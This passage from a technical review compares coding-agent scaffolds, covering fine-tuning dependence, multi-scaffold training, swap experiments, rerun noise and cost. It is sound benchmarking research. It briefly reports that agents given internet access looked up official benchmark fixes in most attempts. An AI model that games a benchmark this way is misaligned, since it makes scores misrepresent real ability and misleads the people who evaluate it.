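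A gain of 15 points from a plan is large, but it is weak evidence about scaffold conventions. The planner had up to 500 turns to explore the code before the fixing began, so Sonnet, a much stronger model, could do part of the job by naming the faulty file and describing the repair in its plan. The small model's own plan added 5.4 points, but it also came with that extra exploration. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet beat Opus because its plans were easier for a small model to follow. That may be so, but the difference is under 4 points, and two reruns of the same setup can differ by about that much.

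In the second experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues tried to build planning into a model through training. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, worked through training issues in Claude Code, writing a plan and then carrying it out. They kept the 576 runs that solved their issue and fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on them in two ways. Training on the planning phase alone raised its score without a plan from 42.8% to 53.8%, and asking it to plan first did not raise it further (53.2%). Training on both phases gave 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one, close to the score with a plan from Opus.

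Thangarajah and colleagues interpret the first result as implicit planning, because the model improved without writing a plan, and the extra 3 points in the second as skill at using a plan. The 10-point gains are well beyond chance, but the 3-point difference is not. They acknowledge that the gains might also come from practice with any successful Claude Code runs, and they did not train a control on execution alone or on poor plans.

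For the third experiment, they took the model trained on both phases to scaffolds it had never seen.

| Scaffold (% solved) | Before, no plan | Before, own plan | After, no plan | After, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (training version) | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 13.0 points in Claude Code, 3.4 in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent, and conclude that the model learned a planning skill that transfers. Those figures compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. When neither model has a plan, the gains are 10.0, 1.6 and 3.8 points. Some of the improvement seems to transfer, but most of it appeared only in Claude Code. The trained model also did well in a newer release of Claude Code (57.2% with its own plan), but they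 did not run the untrained model there.

The same table shows how training can create a scaffolding gain. Without a plan, Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent grew from 7.4 points before fine-tuning to 13.6 after, although Claude Code had not changed. The model also went from doing better in OpenCode than in Claude Code to doing 5.2 points better in Claude Code. These are single runs, and the 6-point growth in the lead over mini-SWE-agent is about twice the standard deviation expected from rerun noise in a comparison of four scores. Still, a researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model would have credited all 13.6 points to Claude Code's design.

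### Format, habit or ability

A model can fail in an unfamiliar scaffold because the scaffold cannot parse its output, because the model has the wrong habits for that scaffold, or because the model cannot do the task. These causes need different remedies.

Format errors are the easiest to fix. SWE-Lego needed a better translation of its tool calls to work in OpenCode, much as GLM 5.1 needed a better adapter in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. SERA and Nex-N1 at first failed completely in Claude Code for a similar reason. Their developers had fine-tuned them for contexts of 32,768 tokens, which conflicted with Claude Code's output limit of 32,000. The runs worked after Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context length.

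In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate habit from ability, using Qwen3-4B on tasks that require several function calls in a row. Their scaffolds differ mainly in whether the model writes a call as a native tool call, as JSON or as Python. When they fine-tuned the model only on runs with native calls, its score with native calls rose from 44.6% to 53.8%, but its score with JSON fell from 33.5% to 0.1%.

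They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on JSON and Python runs. It solved 47.4% of the tasks with JSON and 52.5% with Python, but only 8.5% with native calls, far below its score before fine-tuning. To restore the missing skill, they used what they call rehearsal, in which the instructions list the exact calls to make, so the model practises operating the scaffold but learns very little about solving tasks. Rehearsal alone gave 32.5% with native calls. Combined with the JSON and Python runs, it gave 58.8%, slightly more than training on solved tasks with native calls (55.2%). The model had therefore learned to solve the tasks from the JSON and Python runs, and the 8.5% score came almost entirely from its inability to act through the native format.

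Reordering the model's input can be enough to cause such a loss. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B by reinforcement learning to operate simple web pages. At each step the scaffold gave the model a record with fields for the task, the state of the page and the available actions. Reversing the order of these fields cut success from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the information, the actions and the best choice at every step stayed the same. Presenting the actions as a list made little difference (86.0%), while shifting the codes for the actions cut success to 57.1%.

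Mu and colleagues split a model's result in a scaffold into two parts:

result = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best result any model could get in that scaffold, and the mismatch is how far this model falls short of the ceiling by choosing badly. The result measure rewards success and subtracts a penalty for departing from the untrained model's choices, so it can be negative. For the web agent, the ceiling was 0.438 with either order of fields. The mismatch was 0.015 in the original order, giving a result of 0.423, and 0.484 in the reversed order, giving a result of −0.046. Training in one fixed scaffold can change only the mismatch. Swapping the scaffold of a finished model can change both the ceiling and the mismatch, and the score alone does not show how much each changed.

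It is unclear how much of Nebius's 29-point drop in mini-SWE-agent comes from habit. Its base model solved only 14.0% of the tasks there, about half its score in the other scaffolds, so these models seem to be weak with a bare command line regardless of fine-tuning. Thangarajah and colleagues did not run anything like rehearsal. They also acknowledge that their scaffolds differ in tool formats, turn handling and context management as well as planning, and that they did not test these separately.

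The type of training matters too. Lee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in one scaffold did not lower scores in the others. On MedAgentBench, which has agents work with patient records, training in the benchmark's own scaffold raised the score there from 36.1% to 59.8%, and scores in the other three scaffolds stayed the same or rose. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trained the model only on tokens it had produced itself, whereas their supervised fine-tuning trained it on every token in a run, including text the scaffold had written. But the web agent that Mu and colleagues tested was also trained by reinforcement learning, so this kind of training does not always prevent dependence on the scaffold.

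### Training in many scaffolds

If practice in one scaffold causes the dependence, practice in several should reduce it. KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes three ways a model overfits to a single scaffold. It may become fixed on one format for tool calls, or rely on the history appearing in a particular order. It may also depend on the scaffold's prompts to reflect or stop, and fail to plan without them. The team therefore varied all three during reinforcement learning. They chose mini-SWE-agent for its simple, uncompressed runs, and products such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands because these shorten and rearrange the history as real deployments do. However, the team ran its six benchmark comparisons in Claude Code, one of the training scaffolds, so the results do not show whether training in several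 scaffolds reduced the dependence.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues against training models in commercial products. The prompts in these products contain many instructions that don't affect whether the task succeeds, so the model earns no reward for following them and may learn to ignore them. The products' parts also depend on one another, so it is hard to vary one at a time. Xiaomi instead built small scaffolds from a minimal loop with interchangeable prompts, tools and context management. It trained the model in four of these for coding and tested it in three other scaffolds: Codex, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. During training, the model's average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long development tasks.

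Xiaomi did not report the same training in a single scaffold, so general improvement at coding could account for much of that rise. It reported more detail for its smaller 9B model. Before any of Xiaomi's training, the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored between 36.4% and 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified across seven scaffolds, a spread of 24 points. Supervised fine-tuning on runs from the larger MiMo models narrowed the spread to 6.8 points, and reinforcement learning in four small scaffolds left it unchanged. The spread was therefore wider before training, the reverse of the pattern in points that Thangarajah and colleagues found. The reinforcement learning added an average of 4.1 points in the four training scaffolds and 2.5 in the three others, so a little dependence on the training scaffolds remained.

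In a controlled comparison reported in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided a scaffold into five parts (system prompt, tools, presentation of tool results, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gives 243 possible scaffolds. For instance, the tools had their usual names, other descriptive names or meaningless names. The workflow was free, began with a plan, or added a progress check every three steps.

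To choose a small but balanced set of training scaffolds, they required every pair of versions from two different parts to appear together equally often. Two parts with three versions each have nine pairs, so the number of scaffolds must be a multiple of nine. Such a design also needs at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 scaffolds, so the smallest set has 18, with each version in six scaffolds and each pair in two.

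They used reinforcement learning to train models on office-style tasks, such as working with files, in either the plainest scaffold or all 18. They then tested both versions in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code. Their 30B model scored as follows on ClawGym-Bench, a set of similar tasks:

| Training | Plainest scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 34.8 | 37.6 |
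| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

A model trained in one scaffold lost 11.7 points in unseen combinations, while one trained in 18 scaffolds lost 1.0. The broader training barely lowered performance in the plainest scaffold. Bai and colleagues also found that training in multiple scaffolds beat single-scaffold training with a 4B model, with a second algorithm and on two other benchmarks.

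In Claude Code the benefit was much smaller. The model trained in 18 scaffolds scored 10 points lower there than in the plainest scaffold, compared with 13.8 points lower for the model trained in one. Before training, the model did slightly better in Claude Code than in the unseen combinations, but after training in 18 scaffolds it did 9 points worse there. It seems to have learned the family of scaffolds it trained in more than scaffolds in general. The gap did not appear on PinchBench, a benchmark of everyday research, coding and scheduling tasks, where the model scored about 59% in the unseen combinations and 60% in Claude Code.

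The benefit of training in many scaffolds also depends on which single scaffold it is compared with. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model in each of three other single scaffolds, and it transferred better every time than when trained in the plainest one. The best of the three had altered tool names, heavy compaction and regular progress checks. Trained in that scaffold, the model averaged 36.1% in Claude Code across three benchmarks, almost as much as when trained in all 18 (37.2%). In the unseen combinations, training in all 18 led by more, 40.9% against 35.8%.

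Training in more scaffolds did not always help. Training in all 243 gave worse results than training in the balanced 18, although the 243 included the ones used for testing. With 300 training steps of 16 tasks each, each scaffold would get about 20 tasks if there were 243 scaffolds and about 270 if there were 18. Training in 18 scaffolds picked at random also gave worse results than training in the balanced set.

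*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports only modest gains over supervised fine-tuning in the training scaffolds, and no significant gain in a scaffold kept out of training. The differences between scaffolds remained much larger than the gains from training.

### What to expect of frontier models

Developers of the strongest closed models don't publish which scaffolds they train in, so outsiders have to infer from scores how much a model depends on its scaffold. A model trained mostly in its native scaffold should do better there than in a generic one. The native scaffold's lead could grow with further training even if nobody improved the software, as Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent did in the DCAS experiment. When GPT models do better in Codex CLI, familiarity is one possible explanation. If a model was trained in a wide mix of scaffolds, its scores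 should vary little across similar scaffolds and drop more in unusual ones.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of model and scaffold pairings, cites a result that fits the first case. Polar, a method for reinforcement learning in unmodified scaffolds, improved a Qwen model by 0.6 points in its native scaffold, Qwen Code, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model had probably learned most of what it could in Qwen Code and had much more to learn about Codex.

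The size of the effect in frontier models is harder to predict. Apart from Xiaomi's larger models, the experiments above used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the collapses to near zero followed supervised fine-tuning in one narrow format. Xiaomi's results suggest that a developer with enough resources can keep the dependence small by mixing scaffolds during training. A developer that expects most customers to use its own product may have little reason to do so.

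Outsiders could test whether a model relies on familiarity with its native scaffold without knowing which scaffolds it was trained in. They could give the native scaffold's tools different but equally descriptive names and reorder the prompt, while keeping the tools' functions the same. Since the scaffold would still offer the same help, a large drop in the model's score would point to familiarity.

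A model's dependence on its old scaffold can also make a useful new one look bad. Mu and colleagues gave their web agent a scaffold that let it make two clicks in one step. This raised the ceiling slightly but raised the mismatch about ten times as much, so the agent's success rate fell. After further training in the new scaffold, the agent did better than a copy given the same amount of extra training in the old one. A company that can retrain its model can get that benefit, but an outside builder who can't would see only the initial drop and would probably discard the change.

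## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Anyone with access to a frontier model can swap its scaffold, even without knowing how the developer trained the model. Most researchers who published swaps ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so a gap of several points could be chance. To account for this, Liu and Han, at Shandong University, also reran unchanged setups and compared the effect of a swap with the effect of a rerun.

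### Seven models in three scaffolds

Liu and Han used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent nearly as their makers ship them. The first two are full products with typed tools and automatic compaction. mini-SWE-agent has neither, and without compaction a run ends when its history no longer fits in the context window. The seven models were Claude Opus 5.5, two Qwen models, two DeepSeek Flash models, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview.

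The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han dropped eight whose tests need a public website and split the other 492 into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators rated as taking more than an hour, where a scaffold seemed most likely to matter. The large set has the remaining 447, of which 445 gave usable scores. All seven models ran the hard set and four ran the large one.

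The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the official fix in 312 of 439 attempts, mostly on GitHub. They passed 96% of those attempts, compared with 71% of the attempts that never used the network. If the agents had kept that access, a scaffold with better web tools could have scored higher just by making the official fixes easier to find.

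The table shows the share of the large set that each pair solved. Where Liu and Han ran a setup twice, the figure is the average of both runs. The Opus row covers the 391 tasks that Opus 5.5 completed in all three scaffolds.

| Model (% solved) | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
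| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Claude Code, an elaborate scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one, by an average of 0.2 points over the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This difference is a direct estimate of the scaffolding gain, and it is close to zero. On the hard set, each scaffold came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh.

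Opus 5.5 is the fairest test of Claude Code, because Claude Code reaches other companies' models through a compatibility layer that might lower their scores. With Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by about 2 points on the large set, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and had no lead on the hard set. Liu and Han also varied Claude Code itself, using the earlier Opus 5 on the hard set. The model solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs with Claude Code unchanged, 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 with a release of Claude Code one year older.

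### Swaps compared with reruns

Averages can hide a scaffold that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so Liu and Han counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, the median scaffold swap flipped 13% of tasks, the same as the median rerun, while changing the model but not the scaffold flipped 26%. On the large set, where they ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in every scaffold, a scaffold swap flipped 7 to 8% of tasks and a rerun flipped 6 to 8%. Pass rates change much less because most flips cancel out.

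They also looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably wins. In 12 cases, exactly one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two rounds. The same scaffold won both times in 5 of these cases and the winner changed in the other 7, which is about what coin tosses would give. Swapping scaffolds also changed which files the agents edited about as much as a rerun did. On a scale where 1 means that two runs edited exactly the same files, reruns scored 0.80, scaffold swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74.

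The three scaffolds may still differ in quality. A scaffold that solved one extra task in 45 would gain 2 points, too small a difference to detect when the results of five or six tasks flip anyway.

### What 45 and 445 tasks can detect

Liu and Han used McNemar's test, which ignores every task on which two runs agree. It calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly. At the 14% disagreement rate they measured, two runs would disagree on about six of 45 tasks. If one scaffold wins all six, the probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Five wins out of five would give 6.3%, which is above it.

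At that rate of disagreement, no difference would be large enough for the test to detect it 80% of the time on the hard set. The test would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. It would easily catch a scaffold that broke the model outright, because such a scaffold would cause far more disagreement. With 445 tasks, the test would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

A single run can mislead even on the large set, as the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

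The evidence that the gain is zero is therefore strong for the average but weaker for any one model, where a real difference of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Vendors advertise gains of about that size. Liu and Han cite one that advertises a gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code with its own model.

### Where the pairing mattered

With Qwen3.8-27B on the large set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, and Liu and Han traced much of this gap to OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens on a single model response. When Qwen reasoned past that limit, OpenCode ended the run instead of prompting the model to continue. This happened in 34 runs, of which 33 failed, and in 32 of them the agent had not changed any code. Claude Code cut off Qwen's responses in more runs, 52, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one run this way. mini-SWE-agent never hit the limit.

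When Liu and Han left out the tasks where a limit or a fault had ended either run, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 against mini-SWE-agent. The cap therefore seems to explain about half of the gap. Their attempts to fix the problem were less conclusive. Raising the cap to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode Claude Code's "continue" prompt on 41 tasks it had failed after being cut off. It passed 63%, against 59% when they reran the unmodified OpenCode on the same tasks. Most of the cut-offs did not happen again, so the new prompt was rarely needed.

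OpenCode also led with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 14 percentage points on the 45 hard tasks. It solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the large set, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. The 14-point lead is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, so some of it is probably luck, and nobody has found a cause for it.

Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested it on the hard set, with two runs for each setting. The model's pass rate dropped from 31% to 20% in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold, but rose slightly in Claude Code (23% to 26%) and OpenCode (15% to 18%). Claude Code thus went from about 8 points below mini-SWE-agent to about 6 points above it. This bears on absorption because it is what one would expect if reasoning performs some of the functions that an elaborate scaffold otherwise provides. But it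 rests on 12 tasks whose results changed in mini-SWE-agent, ten for the worse and two for the better. HY4-Preview also solved fewer hard tasks in Claude Code without reasoning (18 instead of 23), so an elaborate scaffold may not always make up for the loss.

### Swaps on other coding tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 642 tasks from a cleaned-up version of a benchmark harder than SWE-bench Verified. Three open-weight models each ran in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi, a small open-source scaffold with tools for reading, searching and editing. Each pairing of model and scaffold got one counted attempt per task, without internet access.

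| Model (% solved) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

The first two models had almost no room to improve. Inkling had more, and it did clearly worse in Pi than in the other scaffolds. But the minimal scaffold here is mini-SWE-agent, and OpenCode beat it by only 1.7 points with Inkling, which is within chance. The gain from scaffolding was therefore near zero, even though Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds.

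Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, used command-line tasks, which include building software, recovering data and training small models. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 once each on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, in the open-source scaffolds Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen solved 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. Of these gaps only the 8 points for MiniMax come close to statistical significance. (The paper's own breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks, 17 instead of 19 for MiniMax in Goose.)

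The scaffolds differed more in how their runs failed than in their scores, and the pattern was similar for both models. Agents in Goose tended to stop without a solution. Agents in OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone who has to check the agent's work might care more about how it fails than about a few points in score.

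If training ties a model to its developer's software, the model should do better in its native scaffold. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on private tasks that had no documented route into the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's agent kit and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex kit, and both also ran in deepagents, a scaffold that works with any model. Each pairing attempted the same 80 tasks twice. Opus solved 48.8% in its native scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% and 54.4%. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the interval for Opus runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so a sizeable effect in either direction is still possible.

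The Opus average combines two opposite results. The native scaffold trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from real company codebases and led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi calculated that shuffling the task labels would produce a gap this large between the two groups only 0.3% of the time. But he chose the split after seeing the data, and he says a new experiment should test it. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because he included all 24 tasks on which the two native setups had disagreed in a first pass over 256 tasks. Those tasks make up 30% of the sample, compared with 9% of the first pass.

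All of these tasks are single jobs. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave agents chains of 20 requests on one codebase, where each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one. An agent completes a chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests. They ran four models on 58 chains in mini-SWE-agent and three larger scaffolds. The table shows how many chains each pair of model and scaffold completed.

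| Model (chains of 58) | mini-SWE-agent | Codex CLI | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No larger scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent with any model. In five of the twelve comparisons, the larger scaffold scored significantly lower, by as much as 29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex CLI. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better in Codex CLI, its native scaffold, than in mini-SWE-agent.

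Much of mini-SWE-agent's lead comes from chains where the agent made a mistake and later repaired it. If chains with any failed request or broken test are excluded, Codex CLI and OpenHands come within two chains of mini-SWE-agent for every model except GLM-5.3-Flash, which broke working code much more often in the larger scaffolds.

Each request starts a new conversation, so the conversations are short even though the chains are long. In mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5.5 needed a median of 216 model calls per chain, or about 11 per request. There was therefore little context to compact, and the experiment doesn't show whether compaction would help in a single session that runs for many hours.

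### Differences in cost

Scaffolds differ much more in cost than in score, and the size of the cost difference depends on the model. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each run from its tokens and the vendor's list prices. On the hard set, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as OpenCode. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reported on an earlier version of the study with five models. The cost tripled with only one of them.

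The cost of a run depends on how much fixed text the scaffold sends with every model call, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But a minimal scaffold isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and because the history grows with every step, it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent. HY4-Preview was also most expensive to run in mini-SWE-agent.

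HarnessTax, a study by researchers at UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and Arena, a company that ranks models, found a similar pattern. The researchers tested seven models in three scaffolds, and success rates hardly changed from one to another, according to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum. Fuentes Leone (2026), in *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*, reports that Claude Fable 5 passed about 97% of tasks in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi, and that Claude Code's first model call carried ten times as much context. Tunguz (2026), in *The Harness Margin Opportunity*, reports that none of 42 scaffold comparisons showed a significant difference in quality, though the most expensive scaffold cost 1.1 to 5.1 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

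A lack of significant differences is hard to interpret without the number of tasks. HarnessTax used SWE-bench Lite, whose full set has 300 tasks. At the disagreement rate that Liu and Han measured, one run of each scaffold on 300 tasks would reliably detect only gaps of about 6 points or more. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a scaffold with only a command line was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, but it used 100 tasks, which would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

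Token counts can be wrong as well. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, a far wider gap than the cost differences that Liu and Han or the HarnessTax team measured. But by their figures, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, too few to be plausible for an agent that resends its history at every step. Even mini-SWE-agent sent about 1,400 in its first call in Liu and Han's runs. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a single field that Goose reports, which may omit most of the resent text. They mention differences in token accounting as a possible factor but consider the ratio robust.

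Arjmandi made and corrected a mistake of this kind. Some scaffolds include cached tokens in their input count and others list them separately, but he had treated them all the same way, which overstated the cost of deepagents by a factor of 5 to 8. After the correction, deepagents still cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the native scaffold with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. The Opus figure is uncertain because 58 runs have no usage record.

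### Harness-Bench and the 23.8-point spread

Other researchers have reported much wider gaps in scores. Guo and colleagues note that GPT-5's scores on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex CLI, though those are separate submissions and not a controlled swap. In the most prominent controlled result, the scores of six scaffolds running the same pool of models spanned 23.8 points. Liu and Han cite that figure from an earlier version of *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

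The current version no longer reports that figure. It covers seven scaffolds and ten models on 274 everyday work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents, plus 26 tasks with images for seven of the models. A program checks the finished files and gives partial credit for each part of the job. An agent that leaks sensitive data or tampers with protected files gets zero. Averaged over all models and tasks, the scaffolds score between 59.7 and 66.3, a spread of 6.6 points. On the 274 tasks, the spread between scaffolds is 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

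That is still wider than what Liu and Han found, and several differences between the studies help to explain it.

Two of the seven scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot, account for much of the spread. Without them, the median spread within a model falls from 7.0 to 3.8 points. Dropping the weakest scaffolds after the fact always narrows a spread, but Nanobot came last with six of the ten models, which is unlikely to be chance. One likely reason is that Nanobot's compaction sometimes replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had seen it, which Yao and colleagues found in 38 of the 237 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs they inspected. The three scaffolds in the Shandong study are mature products or well-tested research tools, and none of them does this.

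Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold once. If their scores vary between runs as much as SWE-bench scores do, seven equally good scaffolds would show a spread of about 5.5 points on 274 tasks by chance alone, close to the low end of the spreads they found. Partial credit may make their scores steadier, but nobody has measured this. They also picked the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points, so some models do seem to work better with particular scaffolds.

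**Tasks and scoring.** A SWE-bench task is scored on whether a single code change passes its tests. A Harness-Bench task may require a report, an updated register and a set of reminders that all agree, so an agent can get the main decision right and still leave something out. Only about 26% of general-task runs therefore earn full credit, and that rate varies more between scaffolds than the average score does. With GLM-5.3, the spread is 13.5 points for full credit and 8.5 for the average score. Work outside coding doesn't always produce a wide spread, though. Liu and Han tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks and found that no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

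How a study handles time limits also affects its scores. Arjmandi stopped agents after 20 minutes and graded whatever they had written, and 22 of the 81 stopped runs had a correct solution. If he had counted all stopped runs as failures, as he originally planned, he would have penalised whichever scaffold takes longer to finish.

**Model strength.** In Harness-Bench, the scores of models with higher averages tended to vary less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). Qwen's 39-point gap between scaffolds came mostly from Goose and Nanobot. Goose has no tool for reading text files, but Qwen kept trying to call one, 68 times in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected. Other models switched to the shell. Even after Qwen found another way to open a file, it often failed to recover.

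Qwen3.8-27B also appears in the Shandong study, but the scaffolds ranked differently there. OpenCode was its worst scaffold by 8 to 9 points on SWE-bench Verified and its best in Harness-Bench, with 65.1 against 61.7 for Claude Code. The limit on response length may explain the change in ranking. Yao and colleagues set it to the maximum that each model supports, so OpenCode would have cut off fewer of Qwen's answers.

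Some of the large gaps have no explanation yet. It is unclear what produced the original 23.8 points, or how much of the later drop comes from new tasks, new models or newer scaffolds. On the 26 image tasks, Kimi K3 averaged 28.1 in Codex, where it got full credit on none of them, and 72.7 in OpenClaw. Inkling's weakness in Pi, GLM-5.3-Flash's tendency to break working code in larger scaffolds and the opposite results for Opus 4.8 on company code and contest problems are also unexplained. The scaffolds in these cases differ in many ways at once, so finding a cause would take experiments that change one part at a time and repeat each run.

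## How much of the variation in agent scores belongs to the scaffold

Running one model in different scaffolds shows how much its score changes, but not whether that change is large compared with the differences between models. To compare the two, researchers run several models in several scaffolds and calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold. The scaffold's share ranges from under 1% to almost 90%, mostly because the studies test different models, scaffolds and tasks.

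### Splitting a table of scores

In an invented example, two models each run twice in two scaffolds.

| Invented scores (%) | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 49, 51 | 59, 61 | 55 |
| Model B | 69, 71 | 71, 73 | 71 |
| Scaffold's average | 60 | 66 | 63 |

The overall average is 63%. Model A averages 8 points below it and model B 8 points above, which is the model part. Scaffold X averages 3 points below and scaffold Y 3 points above, which is the scaffold part. From these two parts alone, model A should score 63 − 8 − 3 = 52% in scaffold X, but it averages 50%. The 2-point difference is the pairing effect, which statisticians call the interaction. It arises because scaffold Y adds 10 points to model A but only 2 to model B. Each run also differs by 1 point from the average for its model and scaffold, which is chance.

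To turn these parts into shares, we square each deviation and add up the squares over all eight runs. The right half of the next table shows the same calculation with model B replaced by a model that scores 12 points lower in both scaffolds, which leaves the two models only 4 points apart.

| Part | Sum of squares | Share | Sum of squares, closer models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 × 8² = 512 | 82% | 8 × 2² = 32 | 22% |
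| Scaffold | 8 × 3² = 72 | 12% | 72 | 50% |
| Interaction | 8 × 2² = 32 | 5% | 32 | 22% |
| Chance | 8 × 1² = 8 | 1% | 8 | 6% |

The scaffold's share rises from 12% to 50%, although scaffold Y still adds 10 points to one model and 2 to the other. The shares add up to 100%, so the rest grows whenever the models' share shrinks. Squaring the gaps also exaggerates the contrast. In the first version, the gap between the models is less than three times the gap between the scaffolds, but the models' share is seven times as large.

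Separating out chance requires running each model-scaffold pair more than once. With a single run, chance is counted as part of the interaction between model and scaffold and, to a lesser degree, as part of the other components. Variation due to chance can be large. In a test with 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks. Rerunning one unchanged setup moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

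### The Binding Constraint Thesis

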